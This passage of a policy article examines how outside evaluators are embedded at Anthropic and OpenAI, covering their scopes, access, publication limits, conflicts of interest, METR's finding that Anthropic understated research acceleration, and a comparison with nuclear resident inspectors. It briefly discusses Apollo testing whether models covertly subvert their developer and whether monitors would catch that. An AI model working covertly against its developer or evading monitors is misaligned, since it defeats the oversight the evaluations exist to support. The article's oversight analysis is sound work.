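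Faculty's claim to independence is weaker. Its owner, Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, and Tom's Guide points out that the Forum's signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic also pays Faculty directly. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, Accenture could lose money from the partnership. A similar arrangement made people doubt Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, but nobody has shown that the partnership has influenced Faculty's work. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

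Anthropic has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. The company would pay them no fee but would still choose whom to invite.

### Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The same week, California's attorney general sued the company and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

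Each organisation has a separate task. Apollo is assessing four claims about subversion, meaning covert work by a model against its developer's intentions. OpenAI claims that training didn't give its models an incentive to do this, that strong tests and deliberate attempts to elicit it don't produce it, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is reassuring only if OpenAI's monitors would have caught misbehaviour, so Apollo has to test the monitors before relying on the record.

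METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can question versions of the model saved during the run, read records of the attempts and look at what the monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR do a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled the scope.

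Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover the right things. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, and uses it to monitor and debug training.

The terms in this table come mainly from the companies' statements as thezvi quotes them.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
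| Scope | Subversion, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | Not reported | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Saved versions, training records and monitoring records from the run | Selected models, OpenAI's tests and results, and safety documents | Model internals |
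| Who pays | Not reported | METR takes no fee | Not reported | Not reported |
| Who picks interviewees | OpenAI approves a list; Apollo can ask for others | Not reported | OpenAI provides researchers | Not reported |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Selected findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
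| Commercial ties | None reported | Free use of OpenAI's models | None reported | A reported approach from OpenAI to buy the company |

Transluce's publication limit could matter a great deal because OpenAI will give Transluce access to unreleased models, and a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed a serious problem in such a model, it could tell the company but not the public.

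The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire gave up a lot of money to stay separate, which counts in its favour. But OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's investors would presumably prefer to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Goodfire had also taken investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so its ties could bias its judgement for or against OpenAI.

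Thezvi thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work, and the task's description supports him. Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers improve their models. The work is worthwhile, but if Goodfire later judged whether those models were safe, it would partly be reviewing its own advice.

### Statements that OpenAI has to confirm

Apollo accepted an unusual rule that bars it from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

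Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week to speed up training. Apollo can check the monitoring records for a gap and, subject to redaction, report any gap as its own finding. If the records are missing or ambiguous, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. OpenAI might confirm it, perhaps explaining that a second monitor was running. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish that it refused and how the refusal affected the assessment, but apparently not what the engineer said.

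The rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be wrong, especially about other teams' work, and an evaluator shouldn't publish office rumors as fact. Asking the company to confirm a statement is an easy way to catch errors, and the right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

Its weakness is that readers can't tell what a refusal means. OpenAI might decline to confirm a baseless rumour or a damaging truth, and Apollo's report could look much the same in both cases. If its contract allows, Apollo could help by reporting the number of refusals and the general subject of each, such as "whether a safeguard was running".

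The process could also expose the engineer. A request to confirm that a monitor was off for a particular week may point to the few people who knew. According to NPR, if someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So soon after the three dismissals, this requirement will probably discourage the people with the most sensitive information from coming forward. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't yet on the list, but an evaluator wouldn't know to ask for someone unless it already knew that person had relevant information.

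### What METR found at Anthropic

The most informative report from inside a developer so far is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work began well before the embedded-evaluator pledge and was separate from it. The assessment still gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve with deep access.

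METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team worked from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR started with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

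The result depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that reasonable alternatives give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. METR suggested that the estimate may fall because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so messier research work may have sped up less.

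METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It was less sure how much of the change was due to AI. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The employees had answered with little thought, and a programmer who works faster may just spend the saved time waiting for a colleague or a computer.

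Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three whose training ended between July and October. An evaluator who could test only public products would have missed the unreleased models.

METR could also compare two versions of the same document. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

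The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure, but Anthropic's threshold was 2, and readers of the public version would have thought the company was more certain of being below it than it was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). An evaluator needed access to both versions to reach this conclusion and freedom to publish to share it with the public.

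McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He repeated the company's reason, that the details could speed up other developers, but admitted that they were also commercially sensitive. The secrecy therefore serves Anthropic's business as well. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence without making any of it public.

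METR disclosed that one member of the team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. Embedding is likely to make such cases more common, because evaluators spend months beside people who need their skills and can pay more than a nonprofit. The companies could do most to prevent this. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised not to hire anyone who had evaluated them in the past year, evaluators would have less reason to use an assessment to impress a potential employer.

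By 23 November METR had listed no newer findings from either company. The agreements at OpenAI were also too recent to have produced much. If the work began when OpenAI announced it, Transluce's six weeks end in late December and Apollo's four months end in mid-March 2027.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly welcome the work but say it is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

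Balesni has said that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's public commitment. He and Korbak have reason to resent the company, but their criticism doesn't rest on their word alone, since OpenAI itself wrote that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

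Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also says no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI could also argue that employees don't see everything. A researcher at a large AI company may have no access to another team's code, so "employee-like" could reasonably mean access to whatever a task requires. But an employee can usually message a colleague without the company's approval. An employee can also stay longer than six weeks and follow a problem from one project to another.

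On the reported terms, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, made a month earlier, comes much closer to employee-like access, so the promise could have been kept at least in part. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. The accord is worded so loosely that the programme may well satisfy it.

The programme has strengths. OpenAI brought in four organisations with different skills, as the Forum's second condition recommends, and Apollo can examine training that earlier outside testers rarely saw. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer whom thezvi quotes, called the collaborations reasonable and a good first step if broader ones follow.

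According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's remit at Anthropic does include the company's practices. Checking company practices matters because the most worrying failures of 2026 were partly organisational. In September, for example, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a training run after an alert. An evaluator assigned to one training run or one set of tests has no clear reason to ask who received the alert.

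Anthropic has not fully kept its own promise either. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish without editorial control, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and new firms such as Faculty may too. A trial period for unfamiliar evaluators is defensible if it is temporary, but Anthropic hasn't said publicly how long an evaluator must wait to move up a tier or what it must do to qualify.

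### The comparison with resident inspectors

According to UA.News, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. Federal rules require the plant's operator to give them office space and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, and bar the operator's staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived.

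METR's team at Anthropic might resemble these inspectors day to day, since both work on site, use the company's facilities and talk to its staff. The resemblance is weaker at OpenAI, which accompanied its summer visitors and now approves the list of people Apollo can interview.

METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. The legal position of nuclear inspectors is very different. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them, decides what they examine and limits how long they stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. A plant that disliked their last report can't refuse them entry.

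A resident inspector who finds an emergency pump that doesn't work can cite a breach of the operator's licence, which requires working safety equipment. If the operator won't fix the pump, the Commission can order the plant to shut down. If METR finds that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't work, it can tell the company and publish its conclusion, but Anthropic can carry on training and selling models unless its own policy or some law requires it to stop.

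Federal rules forbid nuclear operators from punishing workers who raise safety concerns with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whereas an OpenAI employee who talks to Apollo is dealing with a private organisation that the company invited in.

Having a regulator doesn't guarantee good inspection. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, although resident inspectors were on site while it grew. Nuclear inspectors also have detailed technical standards to apply, and few exist for AI. Even with the Commission's powers, METR's staff would have had to decide how to handle evidence that they and Anthropic's researchers found hard to interpret.

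Private evaluators can speak publicly about what they find, an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are mostly confidential by law. METR, for example, could tell the public that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. But their ability to do so depends on a contract that the company can decline to renew.

Anthropic and OpenAI could bring their arrangements closer to resident inspection without waiting for Congress. They could sign multi-year agreements that they can't end early in response to an unfavourable report. They could also give evaluators written permission to take a serious finding directly to a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers to act on it.
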